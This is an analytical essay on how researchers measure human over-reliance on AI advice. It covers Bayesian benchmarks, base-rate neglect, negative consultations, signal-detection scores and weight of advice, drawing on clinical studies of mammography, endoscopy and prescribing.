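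A person may also know something the machine does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the moviegoer has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. In the 70 percent example, suppose the person is sure of the answer in half of the cases and right in 90 percent of those, but can only guess in the other half. Their average accuracy is still 70 percent, but when they are sure and the machine disagrees, the machine is now right only 39 percent of the time. They do best by keeping the answers they are sure of and taking the machine's answer otherwise, which gives 875 correct answers out of 1,000.

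This policy is better than always following the machine, but it still turns a correct first answer into an error in about 38 cases, because some of the guesses were lucky. Even an ideal decision-maker would therefore sometimes abandon a correct answer after wrong advice. To show over-reliance, a study has to find more of these errors than an ideal decision-maker would make.

Whether to follow the machine also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Missing a tumour on a scan may do far more harm than a false alarm. When the person finds a tumour and the machine, which is 85 percent accurate, does not, the chance of a tumour is 29 percent. Overruling the machine is then worthwhile if a miss is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a false alarm, even though the machine is probably right.

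With misses five times as harmful, the person should act whenever either of them sees a tumour. Over 2,000 cases, half of them with tumours, this policy misses 45 tumours and raises 405 false alarms, while always following the machine misses 150 and raises 150. Accuracy falls from 85 to 77.5 percent, but total harm, counted in false alarms, falls from 900 to 630. A study that scores only accuracy would wrongly describe these people as under-relying on the machine. (None of these calculations includes the effort of checking the advice.)

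### An outcome, a policy and a person's calibration

Researchers can judge a single outcome, a policy or a person's calibration, and these judgments may differ. A radiologist who accepts a wrong all-clear has had a bad outcome, but the quality of the radiologist's policy depends on its results over many scans, including those where the advice was right. A person is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that when they are 80 percent sure, they are right about 80 percent of the time.

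Someone who believes that a machine is 99 percent accurate when it is 85 percent accurate is badly calibrated, but will follow it every time, which is the best simple policy. The false belief does harm only when the person has a good reason to overrule the machine and doesn't. Another person may know that the machine is right 85 percent of the time and, for that reason, follow it in 85 percent of disagreements, chosen at random. This person would get about 828 answers right out of 1,000, compared with 850 from always following the machine.

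A common recommendation is to follow an AI system's advice as often as it is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that this guarantees little about the accuracy of people's decisions. If the system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can range from 33 percent, if they reject only correct advice, to 100 percent, if they reject only incorrect advice.

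Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the example where the person is sure half of the time, the best policy is to side with the machine in 69 percent of disagreements. Someone who sided with it equally often but ignored how sure they were would get about 804 answers right instead of 875, and all 71 lost answers would be discrimination loss.

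The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and agreed that participants followed the AI more than the benchmark level, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which a warning to trust it less would not have fixed.

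Clinical data show how misleading it can be to count only the errors that follow wrong advice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected seven sets of diagnoses in which clinicians answered first, saw real or simulated AI advice and then gave a final answer. In one of them, clinicians assessed possible bleeding in short endoscopy videos. They disagreed with the simulated AI in 1,510 of 5,149 judgments:

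| First answer and advice | Kept first answer | Switched to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 410 | 75 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 649 | 376 |

The clinicians gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 75 times but kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 649 times. Their first answers were right 73 percent of the time and their final answers 78 percent, compared with 83 percent for the AI. The clinicians and the AI were both wrong in 367 judgments, compared with about 230 expected if their errors were independent.

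Campagner and colleagues also prove when a team will beat both the person and the machine, assuming that it never changes an answer on which they agree. When they disagree, the answers the team takes from the person must be right more often than not, and so must the answers it takes from the machine. The clinicians in the bleeding study met the second condition but not the first, since 649 of the 1,059 answers they kept when the AI disagreed were wrong. The team beat both the clinicians and the AI in only three of the seven studies.

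### Is over-reliance a form of base-rate neglect?

The calculations so far mostly assume that the two answers are equally likely. When one answer is rare, the same machine deserves less trust when it gives that answer. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a machine that is right 85 percent of the time for both sick and healthy patients will flag 85 of the sick and 135 of the healthy. Only 39 percent of the patients it flags have the disease.

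The frequency of the disease before any test is its base rate, and base-rate neglect means giving it too little weight. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, propose that over-reliance is a case of this neglect. They start from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

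probability of disease after an alarm = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Recall is the share of sick patients that the machine flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients that it flags. On this account, people go wrong by assuming that a patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy before they see the machine's result, or by confusing the machine's recall with the chance that its alarm is correct. In the example, either mistake would make them 85 percent sure that an alarm is correct when the actual chance is 39 percent.

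Researchers could apply the proposal even when nobody can establish whether a judgment is correct, because they would check the reasoning instead of the result. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe a prototype but report no experiment. Users enter their own probability, the prototype shows them the machine's advice and error rates, and it then calculates the combined probability.

The proposal explains only some over-reliance. When both answers are equally likely, ignoring the base rate makes no difference, so any over-reliance must have another cause. Ignoring the base rate should also make people trust an all-clear too little. In the example, an all-clear is correct 98 percent of the time, but someone who ignores the base rate would put the chance at only 85 percent. Yet the students in Skitka's flight simulator missed events because the aid had not announced them.

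Mikhaylova and colleagues avoid some of these problems by letting the starting probability include everything the user knows about the case. But saying that people give too little weight to what they already know nearly restates the definition of automation bias, and does not explain why they do it.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how much weight people give to their own first estimate and to an AI's advice. Their 377 participants used photographs of faces to estimate the probability that each person was over 21, then revised the estimate after an AI system answered "over" or "under". The researchers fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which a weight of 1 means using a source fully. Participants gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.78 and the AI's advice 0.51.

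Economists would call the 0.78 base-rate neglect, although the base rate here is a person's own reading of a face, not a population frequency. But participants underweighted the advice even more, which is the reverse of over-reliance. They left their estimate unchanged 79 percent of the time, and their accuracy rose only from 61.8 to 66.2 percent, while the AI's was 76.3 percent. Telling half of them how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they revised.

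The exact weights are uncertain. The formula assumes that people and the AI make independent errors, so some of the apparent underweighting could be a sensible response to shared errors. Two other models of how people revise their beliefs also fitted the data better.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested base rates more directly. They told 46 people that colds are extremely common, influenza common and dengue fever very rare in Europe, then asked them to diagnose patients from vague symptoms. Before seeing advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they had not ignored its rarity, though they chose influenza about as often as a cold. Advice from a model trained on too many dengue cases pushed them towards dengue, and over time they chose it more often even before seeing the advice.

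The shift towards dengue could mean that the advice caused base-rate neglect, but participants may also have concluded that dengue was common among these patients. That conclusion would have had some basis, because the researchers did not select cases to match the rates they had described. One set of cases had an even spread of the three diseases, and the other had a large share of dengue. Without a clear benchmark, the shift does not show faulty reasoning.

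Base-rate neglect therefore remains a plausible explanation for why people mistakenly believe alarms about rare conditions. A good test would vary how common the condition is, tell participants the true rate, and keep the machine's recall and false-positive rate the same. If people neglect base rates, they should accept alarms almost as often when the condition is rare as when it is common.

### Teams that do worse than the machine

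*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

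Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When it was to identify birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

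Most of these experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. The same three researchers' newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative systems and draws 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern is similar. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

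Accepting wrong advice cannot pull a team's score below the machine's, since the machine alone would have made the same error. If a team scores below the machine and does not change answers on which the person and machine already agreed, it must have rejected correct advice more often than wrong advice. Guo and colleagues point out the resulting contradiction in the literature. Teams that do worse than the AI appear to under-rely on it, yet researchers who count accepted errors often report over-reliance in the same experiments.

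Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use a statistical model's forecasts if they could change them. Collins reanalysed the data from their first experiment, looking only at participants who chose to use the model. When participants could move each forecast by up to 10 points, their changes made no overall difference to accuracy. When they could change 10 of the forecasts by any amount, their changes increased the error. In a critique of an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on anchoring to AI advice, Collins concludes that people more often move too far from a good model's answer than stay too close to it.

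In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment, people who could change the model's forecasts still performed better overall, largely because more of them used the model. A few harmful changes may be acceptable if people would otherwise reject the model and rely on their own less accurate forecasts.

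## Counting the errors that wrong advice causes

A person who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have given the same answer without it, so measuring the harm requires estimating how many of the errors the advice caused. The resulting rate depends heavily on which judgments are included in the total. In the study of possible bleeding in endoscopy videos, clinicians switched from a correct answer to follow wrong advice in 1.5 percent of all judgments, but in 15.5 percent of the judgments where their first answer was correct and the advice was wrong.

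### Errors with and without the machine

The most direct method is to compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each student had correct alerts for three patients, incorrect alerts for three and no alerts for three. Every list of medicines contained one serious mistake, such as a dangerous dose. The incorrect alerts flagged a safe medicine instead of the mistake. The students knew the alerts were occasionally wrong, and the experimenters had told them always to check the built-in drug reference.

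| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the mistake (omission error) | 49.1% (159 of 324) | 8.3% (28 of 338) | 77.8% (277 of 356) |
| Withheld the safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% (24 of 324) | 5.3% (18 of 338) | 64.3% (229 of 356) |

Judging by the last column alone, omission errors were the bigger problem. But students missed almost half of the mistakes even without alerts, so the incorrect system added 28.7 percentage points to omissions and 56.9 to commissions. That makes commissions look twice as serious, which is also misleading, because a student who would have missed the mistake anyway had no correct answer to lose. A fairer comparison divides the increase by the share of cases that people get right on their own:

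share of correct answers lost = (error rate with wrong advice − error rate without advice) / (1 − error rate without advice)

This gives 56 percent for omissions and 61 percent for commissions, so the two kinds of failure did similar damage. The formula holds only if wrong advice never leads anyone to a right answer they would otherwise have missed. If it sometimes does, the true share is higher.

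A comparison with unaided people shows the net effect on a group, but not which individuals the advice misled or whether they looked at the evidence. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, the system's missed mistakes and false alerts always occurred together. A student who had just dealt with an alert may have thought that the patient's only problem was solved, so the missing alert did not necessarily cause the omissions.

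Researchers studying omission errors need a set of problems that the machine missed and the rate at which people detect those problems without its help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study that had both. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for the cancers that the AI missed was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them.

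The researchers also tracked the readers' eye movements. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked less often and for less time at the cancers the AI had failed to mark. This suggests at least some of the errors happened because readers didn't examine the evidence, rather than because they examined it and deferred to the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than readers would normally see.

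Omission rates also say nothing about false alarms. A reader who recalled every woman for further tests would never make an omission error.

### Two clinical experiments without an unaided group

The standard clinical demonstration of automation bias lacks an unaided comparison. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale for categorising findings on breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was real. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

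| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the first row, inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. This gap of 60 points measures how strongly their ratings depended on the suggestion. It doesn't measure the harm from wrong advice alone, because the correct suggestions presumably helped. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not measured performance without the AI. If inexperienced readers would have rated 50 percent of the mammograms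 correctly by themselves, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have rated 75 percent correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 55 points.

BI-RADS has several categories, and a reader can choose a wrong one independently of the AI, so a wrong rating does not prove that the reader followed the AI. Dratsch and colleagues therefore scored the degree of bias separately. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 on this score, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

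The ten correct suggestions at the start matter for deciding whether the readers made a mistake. Sánchez writes that they served to establish the system's credibility. Someone who began with no idea of the system's accuracy, and could tell that all ten were right, would reasonably give the next suggestion about an 11 in 12 chance of being right. Of the next 40 suggestions, 28 were right. The inexperienced readers gave the system a median of nine out of ten for accuracy and their own ratings two out of ten, and it is sensible for anyone who believes that to defer to the system.

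Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it cannot show how often this happens in a screening clinic.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more recent trial, run between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

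Three assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the other group.

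These averages dilute the effect because they cover all six cases, and only three had flawed recommendations. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the adjusted difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The difference was probably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

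As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial also doesn't show that AI training is useless because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

### Answers changed from right to wrong

A negative consultation occurs when someone changes a correct first answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Counting these cases requires people to answer before they see the advice, but it identifies the individual judgments that the advice probably spoiled. To give a rate, the count should be divided by the number of cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

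Campagner et al. (2026) give formulas for two shares that together describe how people respond when advice contradicts their first answer. The first is the share of correct first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong, which was 85 percent (410 of 485) in the bleeding study. The second is the share of wrong first answers that they replace when the advice is right, which was 37 percent (376 of 1,025) in the same study. For numerical estimates, which people often move only part of the way toward the advice, researchers use the weight of advice instead.

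| Denominator for the 75 negative consultations in the bleeding study | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 5,149 | 1.5% |
| Judgments with wrong advice | 852 | 8.8% |
| Judgments with wrong advice and a correct first answer | 485 | 15.5% |

The rate over all judgments is useful in practice because it measures how often clinicians and the machine together produce this kind of error. But it falls when the machine improves or the clinicians get worse, even if the clinicians' response to wrong advice stays the same.

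Negative consultations leave out people who would rely on the machine instead of looking for themselves, because the experimenter asks everyone to answer before seeing the advice. A clerk who would normally copy the AI system's count without opening the file now has to open it or guess. The method can therefore understate how often people follow wrong advice in ordinary work. It can also overstate the effect of the advice, because people sometimes change their minds just from taking a second look. To correct for that, some participants should reconsider their answers without advice.

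Two often-repeated figures on clinical software, 6 to 11 percent and 26 percent, go back to a 2012 systematic review of automation bias by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. The 6 to 11 percent refers to negative consultations, in which clinicians give up their own correct decisions for erroneous computer advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a later review, repeats the lower number, reporting that this happened "in 6% of cases". This is hard to interpret without the denominator. If the software was wrong in a fifth of all cases and the clinicians had initially answered half of those correctly, 6 percent of all cases would be 60 percent of the cases in which wrong advice could have replaced a correct answer.

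The 26 percent is a relative increase in risk, not the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow. Goddard and colleagues pooled comparisons of clinicians with and without the software and found that wrong advice multiplied the risk of a wrong decision by 1.26. An unaided error rate of 40 percent in such cases would rise to about 50 percent, and a rate of 10 percent would rise to 12.6 percent. In the same relative terms, the incorrect alerts in Lyell and colleagues' experiment increased omissions by 58 percent and made commissions almost nine times as common.

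Relative figures are easy to misreport. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level. The review also says that correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. A probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 percent or less, so the original figure was probably an odds ratio.

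### Telling right advice from wrong

Someone who rejects all advice never follows wrong advice, and someone who accepts all advice never rejects right advice. To separate a general willingness to accept from an ability to discriminate, researchers can borrow signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise. Following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. If H is the share of right advice that a person follows and F is the share of wrong advice, then:

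discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

tendency to accept: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal (bell-shaped) curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. A d′ of 0 means that the person follows wrong advice as often as right advice, and a higher value means that they are better at telling the two apart. A person with a negative c accepts advice readily, while one with a positive c is reluctant to accept it.

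Both formulas need cases with right advice as well as wrong, each with its own denominator. It also matters whether the researcher includes cases where the person already agreed with the machine. The bleeding study can be scored either way, if one assumes that clinicians kept every answer on which they and the AI agreed:

| Cases included | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
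|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements only | 37% (376 of 1,025) | 15% (75 of 485) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| All judgments | 85% (3,648 of 4,297) | 52% (442 of 852) | 0.98 | −0.54 |

The sign of c changes depending on which judgments are counted. Over all judgments, the clinicians look ready to accept advice, but only because they had often reached the same answer on their own. When the AI contradicted them, they were reluctant to accept its advice. Researchers who do not record first answers can calculate only the bottom row, so they may conclude that people accept advice too readily when those people are in fact reluctant to change their answers.

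Nor is a c of 0 the ideal. If right and wrong decisions matter equally whichever way the advice points, the best value depends on p, the share of the advice that is right:

best c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

When the clinicians and the AI disagreed, the AI was right 68 percent of the time, which makes the best c about −1.1. In this model, clinicians who adopted that value without getting better at telling right advice from wrong would accept 93 percent of the right advice and 78 percent of the wrong advice. They would then be right in about 1,056 of the 1,510 disagreements, compared with the actual 786.

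The method works poorly with few trials. Some students in Skitka's flight simulator followed all six wrong instructions, and z is infinite for a proportion of 100 percent. A common correction adds half a case to the number followed and one to the total, which turns six out of six into 6.5 out of seven, or 93 percent. With only six trials, this correction largely determines a student's score. Pooling everyone's answers avoids the problem but hides differences between individuals, as when half the group accepts everything and the other half accepts nothing.

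Even a reliable d′ does not show how a person tells wrong advice from correct advice. They may recognise flawed advice from its wording, or know the subject and notice that the answer is wrong.

### What forced-choice tests hide

Many experiments require an answer to every question. In ordinary life people can say that they don't know, and advice may change how often they say it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

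Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered wrongly. Only some participants could consult the model.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and those with access to it declined 6 percent. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the figures were 44 and 3 percent. Across all the experiments, in the conditions where accuracy earned no money, correct answers fell from 27.5 percent without AI to 9.2 percent with it.

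The third of these experiments to use stored answers shows that a simple accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, and they were reminded of these rules at every question. In the table, accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and any question that was neither answered correctly nor declined counts as wrong.

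| Out of 100 questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| AI available, no payment | 11 | 2 | 87 |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 27 | 41 | 32 |
| AI available, payment for accuracy | 16 | 8 | 76 |

Without payment, access to AI reduced right answers by 17 in every 100 questions and increased wrong answers by 47. Of those 47, 30 were on questions that people would otherwise have left unanswered. A forced-choice test would have made the unaided participants guess at these, mostly wrongly, and the two groups would have looked much more alike. Counting wrong answers separately from unanswered questions matters wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as it was under the payment rules. On these averages, a paid participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI, 36 cents with it, and nothing by declining every question.

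Payment did help a little. In the two experiments with reminders, it raised the share of declined questions among people with AI from 2 to 8 percent and from 1 to 7 percent. It had no clear effect on declining in an earlier experiment that stated the rules only once. In all three experiments, payment increased right answers among people with AI, from 10 to 17 percent, 11 to 16 percent and 7 to 14 percent. Where consulting the AI was optional, paid participants also did so less often, for instance 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. (One sentence in the paper states that payment improved accuracy specifically when AI was unavailable, but the paper's own figures show the opposite.)

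Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would raise the rate of declining by less when AI was available, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments. Payment and AI access had largely separate effects, and even paid participants with AI declined far less often than unpaid participants without it. Showing the advice automatically, as search engines do with AI summaries, produced much the same pattern as letting people ask for it.

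The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to withhold judgment, not their ability to. The effect of payment gives this some support, but 10 cents restored only a small part of that willingness. They also claim that the fall in "don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. This is harder to accept, because the participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to defeat the model. Some leading models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly, so a person used to such systems had some reason to expect a right answer, and part of the fall may have been reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

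One of the experiments also asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, people with AI averaged 75.9 and people without it averaged 29.6, although those with AI were right much less often. Unaided participants declined only 17 percent of the questions in this experiment, compared with 32 to 44 percent in the others without payment, and the researchers suspect that asking for a confidence rating encouraged guessing. A study that measures both confidence and how often people decline to answer should therefore leave the confidence question out for some participants.

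Advice can lower people's confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld. After a short conversation, pairs of participants decided how much money to give each other. Each then predicted how much the other had given, rated their confidence, and saw an estimate labelled as coming from AI. The experimenters set the estimate above or below the participant's own prediction. Confidence fell after the advice, and fell further among people who rejected the advice.

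The two results are compatible. Many of the people answering film questions had no answer of their own, so the AI supplied one. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already committed to a prediction, and the AI contradicted it. But their experiment had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some of the drop might have come from being asked twice.

Soleimanof and Neufeld also looked at how well each person's confidence tracked their accuracy. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48 percent of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14 percent of those with high confidence. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly, confidence made less difference to whether they took the advice. An experiment that records only final answers would miss all of this, including the people who kept their prediction but became less sure of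 it.

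## Separating the pull of a number from trust in the machine

Researchers must ask for a first answer to count changed answers, and asking for one changes the task. In a one-answer design, people see the evidence and the machine's advice together and answer once. In a two-answer design, they answer, see the advice and may then revise. Psychologists call the two-answer design a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems at once, describes it as widely adopted in research on human–AI decisions.

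The one-answer design is closer to how people use most AI tools, but it records only their final answer. If a clerk reports 50 percent after an AI system has answered 60, researchers can't tell whether the system influenced the clerk. The two-answer design shows how much the clerk's estimate changed, but the clerk's first answer can also act as an anchor.

### What a first answer changes

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. The radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and marked those scoring 60 percent or more with a red triangle.

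When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who answered before seeing it. The second group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept about 95 percent of the answers that differed from the AI's. Keeping so many was not good judgment, because the AI was more accurate than they were (94 percent against 90). These figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements.

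However, seeing the AI first was not clearly better. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the AI from the start were correct slightly more often when the AI was right (96 percent against 94) and slightly less often when it was wrong (62 percent against 66). Their accuracy across all findings was 91 percent.

Comparing findings that scored just below and just above the threshold for a red triangle can show how much the flag itself mattered. A finding that scores 61 percent is hardly more likely to be real than one that scores 59, and the radiologists could see both scores, so someone weighing only the evidence should treat the two almost alike. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it.

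The flag did not cause all of that jump. The figure also rose among radiologists who answered first, from 25 to 40 percent, although they had rarely changed an answer after seeing a triangle. The findings just above the threshold were presumably easier to see. The difference between the two jumps, about 13 percentage points, is a better estimate of the effect of an early flag. It comes from a small sample, and it doesn't show that the radiologists trusted the AI too much. With 33 findings to consider on every image, a triangle may have drawn their attention to one they would have passed over.

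The radiologists who answered first may have kept their answers because reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort, as Fogliato and colleagues suggest. Their own answers may also have anchored them. People tend to give advice less weight than it deserves when they compare it with their own opinion, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. According to *Context of advice*, people combine estimates accurately when none of the estimates is their own, so the discounting doesn't come from a general inability to combine them.

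Other experiments also find that what comes first has more influence. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a preregistered study in which about 290 people estimated quantities after seeing an anchor and some background information. Their estimates covered 51 percent of the distance from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came before the information, and 68 percent when it came after. *First Impressions* (2026) reports a similar effect with AI summaries of customer reviews. The summaries influenced opinions most when people read them first, and often didn't change their opinions when they had already read the reviews.

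Five studies seem to show the opposite. In *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015), people who saw advice before forming an opinion gave fewer answers close to it than people who answered first and then revised. Those who saw the advice first used it as a starting point and moved away from it, even when it was good. But *Some Advice on Advice*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, adds that people who answered first were less influenced by bad advice and more accurate overall. So seeing advice first can leave people too close to a bad number and too far from a good one. Counting the answers near the advice would miss this, because the count combines cases of good and bad advice.

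### Weight of advice

With a first answer, a piece of numerical advice and a final answer, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

*GPT has become financially literate* (2023), which used the weight of advice to study advice from a language model, credits the measure to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer. Suppose the clerk reads part of the file and estimates that 30 percent of the claims lack a signature. The AI system answers 60, and the clerk settles on 45. The clerk has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the clerk had stayed at 30 and 1 if the clerk had adopted the system's answer.

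Measuring only how close people end up to the advice doesn't show how far they moved toward it. If the advice is 60, a clerk who finishes at 55 may have started at 30 and moved most of the way (a weight of 0.83), or started at 54 and barely moved (0.17). *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) uses two cases of this kind to explain the advantage of measuring the weight.

The formula divides by zero when the first answer equals the advice, and it is unstable when the two are close. If the clerk starts at 58 and the system says 60, a final answer of 57 gives a weight of −0.5, and a final answer of 61 gives 1.5. Either change may only mean that the clerk rounded differently the second time.

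Researchers usually handle these problems by discarding cases and trimming values. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasting, excluded rounds where the first forecast and the advice were less than five units apart and limited every ratio to the range from 0 to 1. The average weight was then 0.41 for advice from a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. The paper's main analysis estimated one weight for each source from all the rounds together and gave 0.55 for both. Neither number is wrong, but if one paper reports 0.41 and another reports 0.55, the difference may come from their methods rather than their participants.

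Trimming can also make a number appear to have influence when it had none. Suppose someone ignores a random number but answers a little inconsistently. Their first answer is 30, the number is 40, and their second answer is 27 on one occasion and 33 on another. The two weights are −0.3 and 0.3, which average to zero. Trimming changes the −0.3 to 0, which raises the average to 0.15. This matters little for a machine's advice, where typical weights are around 0.4 or more, but it could produce the whole result in a test of whether a meaningless number has any effect.

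Very different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. A group in which everyone moves 43 percent of the way towards the advice has the same average as a group in which 43 percent of people copy it and the rest ignore it. The first pattern suggests that people are adjusting from an anchor or averaging two opinions, and the second that they are deciding whom to believe. Researchers should therefore report the distribution of weights.

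People who start further from an AI's recommendation have further to move, so the distance they move in plain units is not a substitute for the share of the gap they close. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked investments and rated how likely they were to invest, before and after an AI recommendation. Those who had disagreed with the AI most moved furthest towards it (initial disagreement had a correlation of 0.40 with the change in ranking), but they rated its advice as less correct. This does not by itself show a pull that works without trust. If everyone had moved 40 percent of the way, those with the largest disagreements would still have moved the most, and those who already agreed with the AI could not have moved towards it at all.

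The most serious fault of the weight of advice is that it doesn't distinguish sensible updating from anchoring. If the person and the machine make independent errors and neither leans consistently high or low, the best weight depends on how large their errors usually are:

best weight of advice = s² / (s² + a²)

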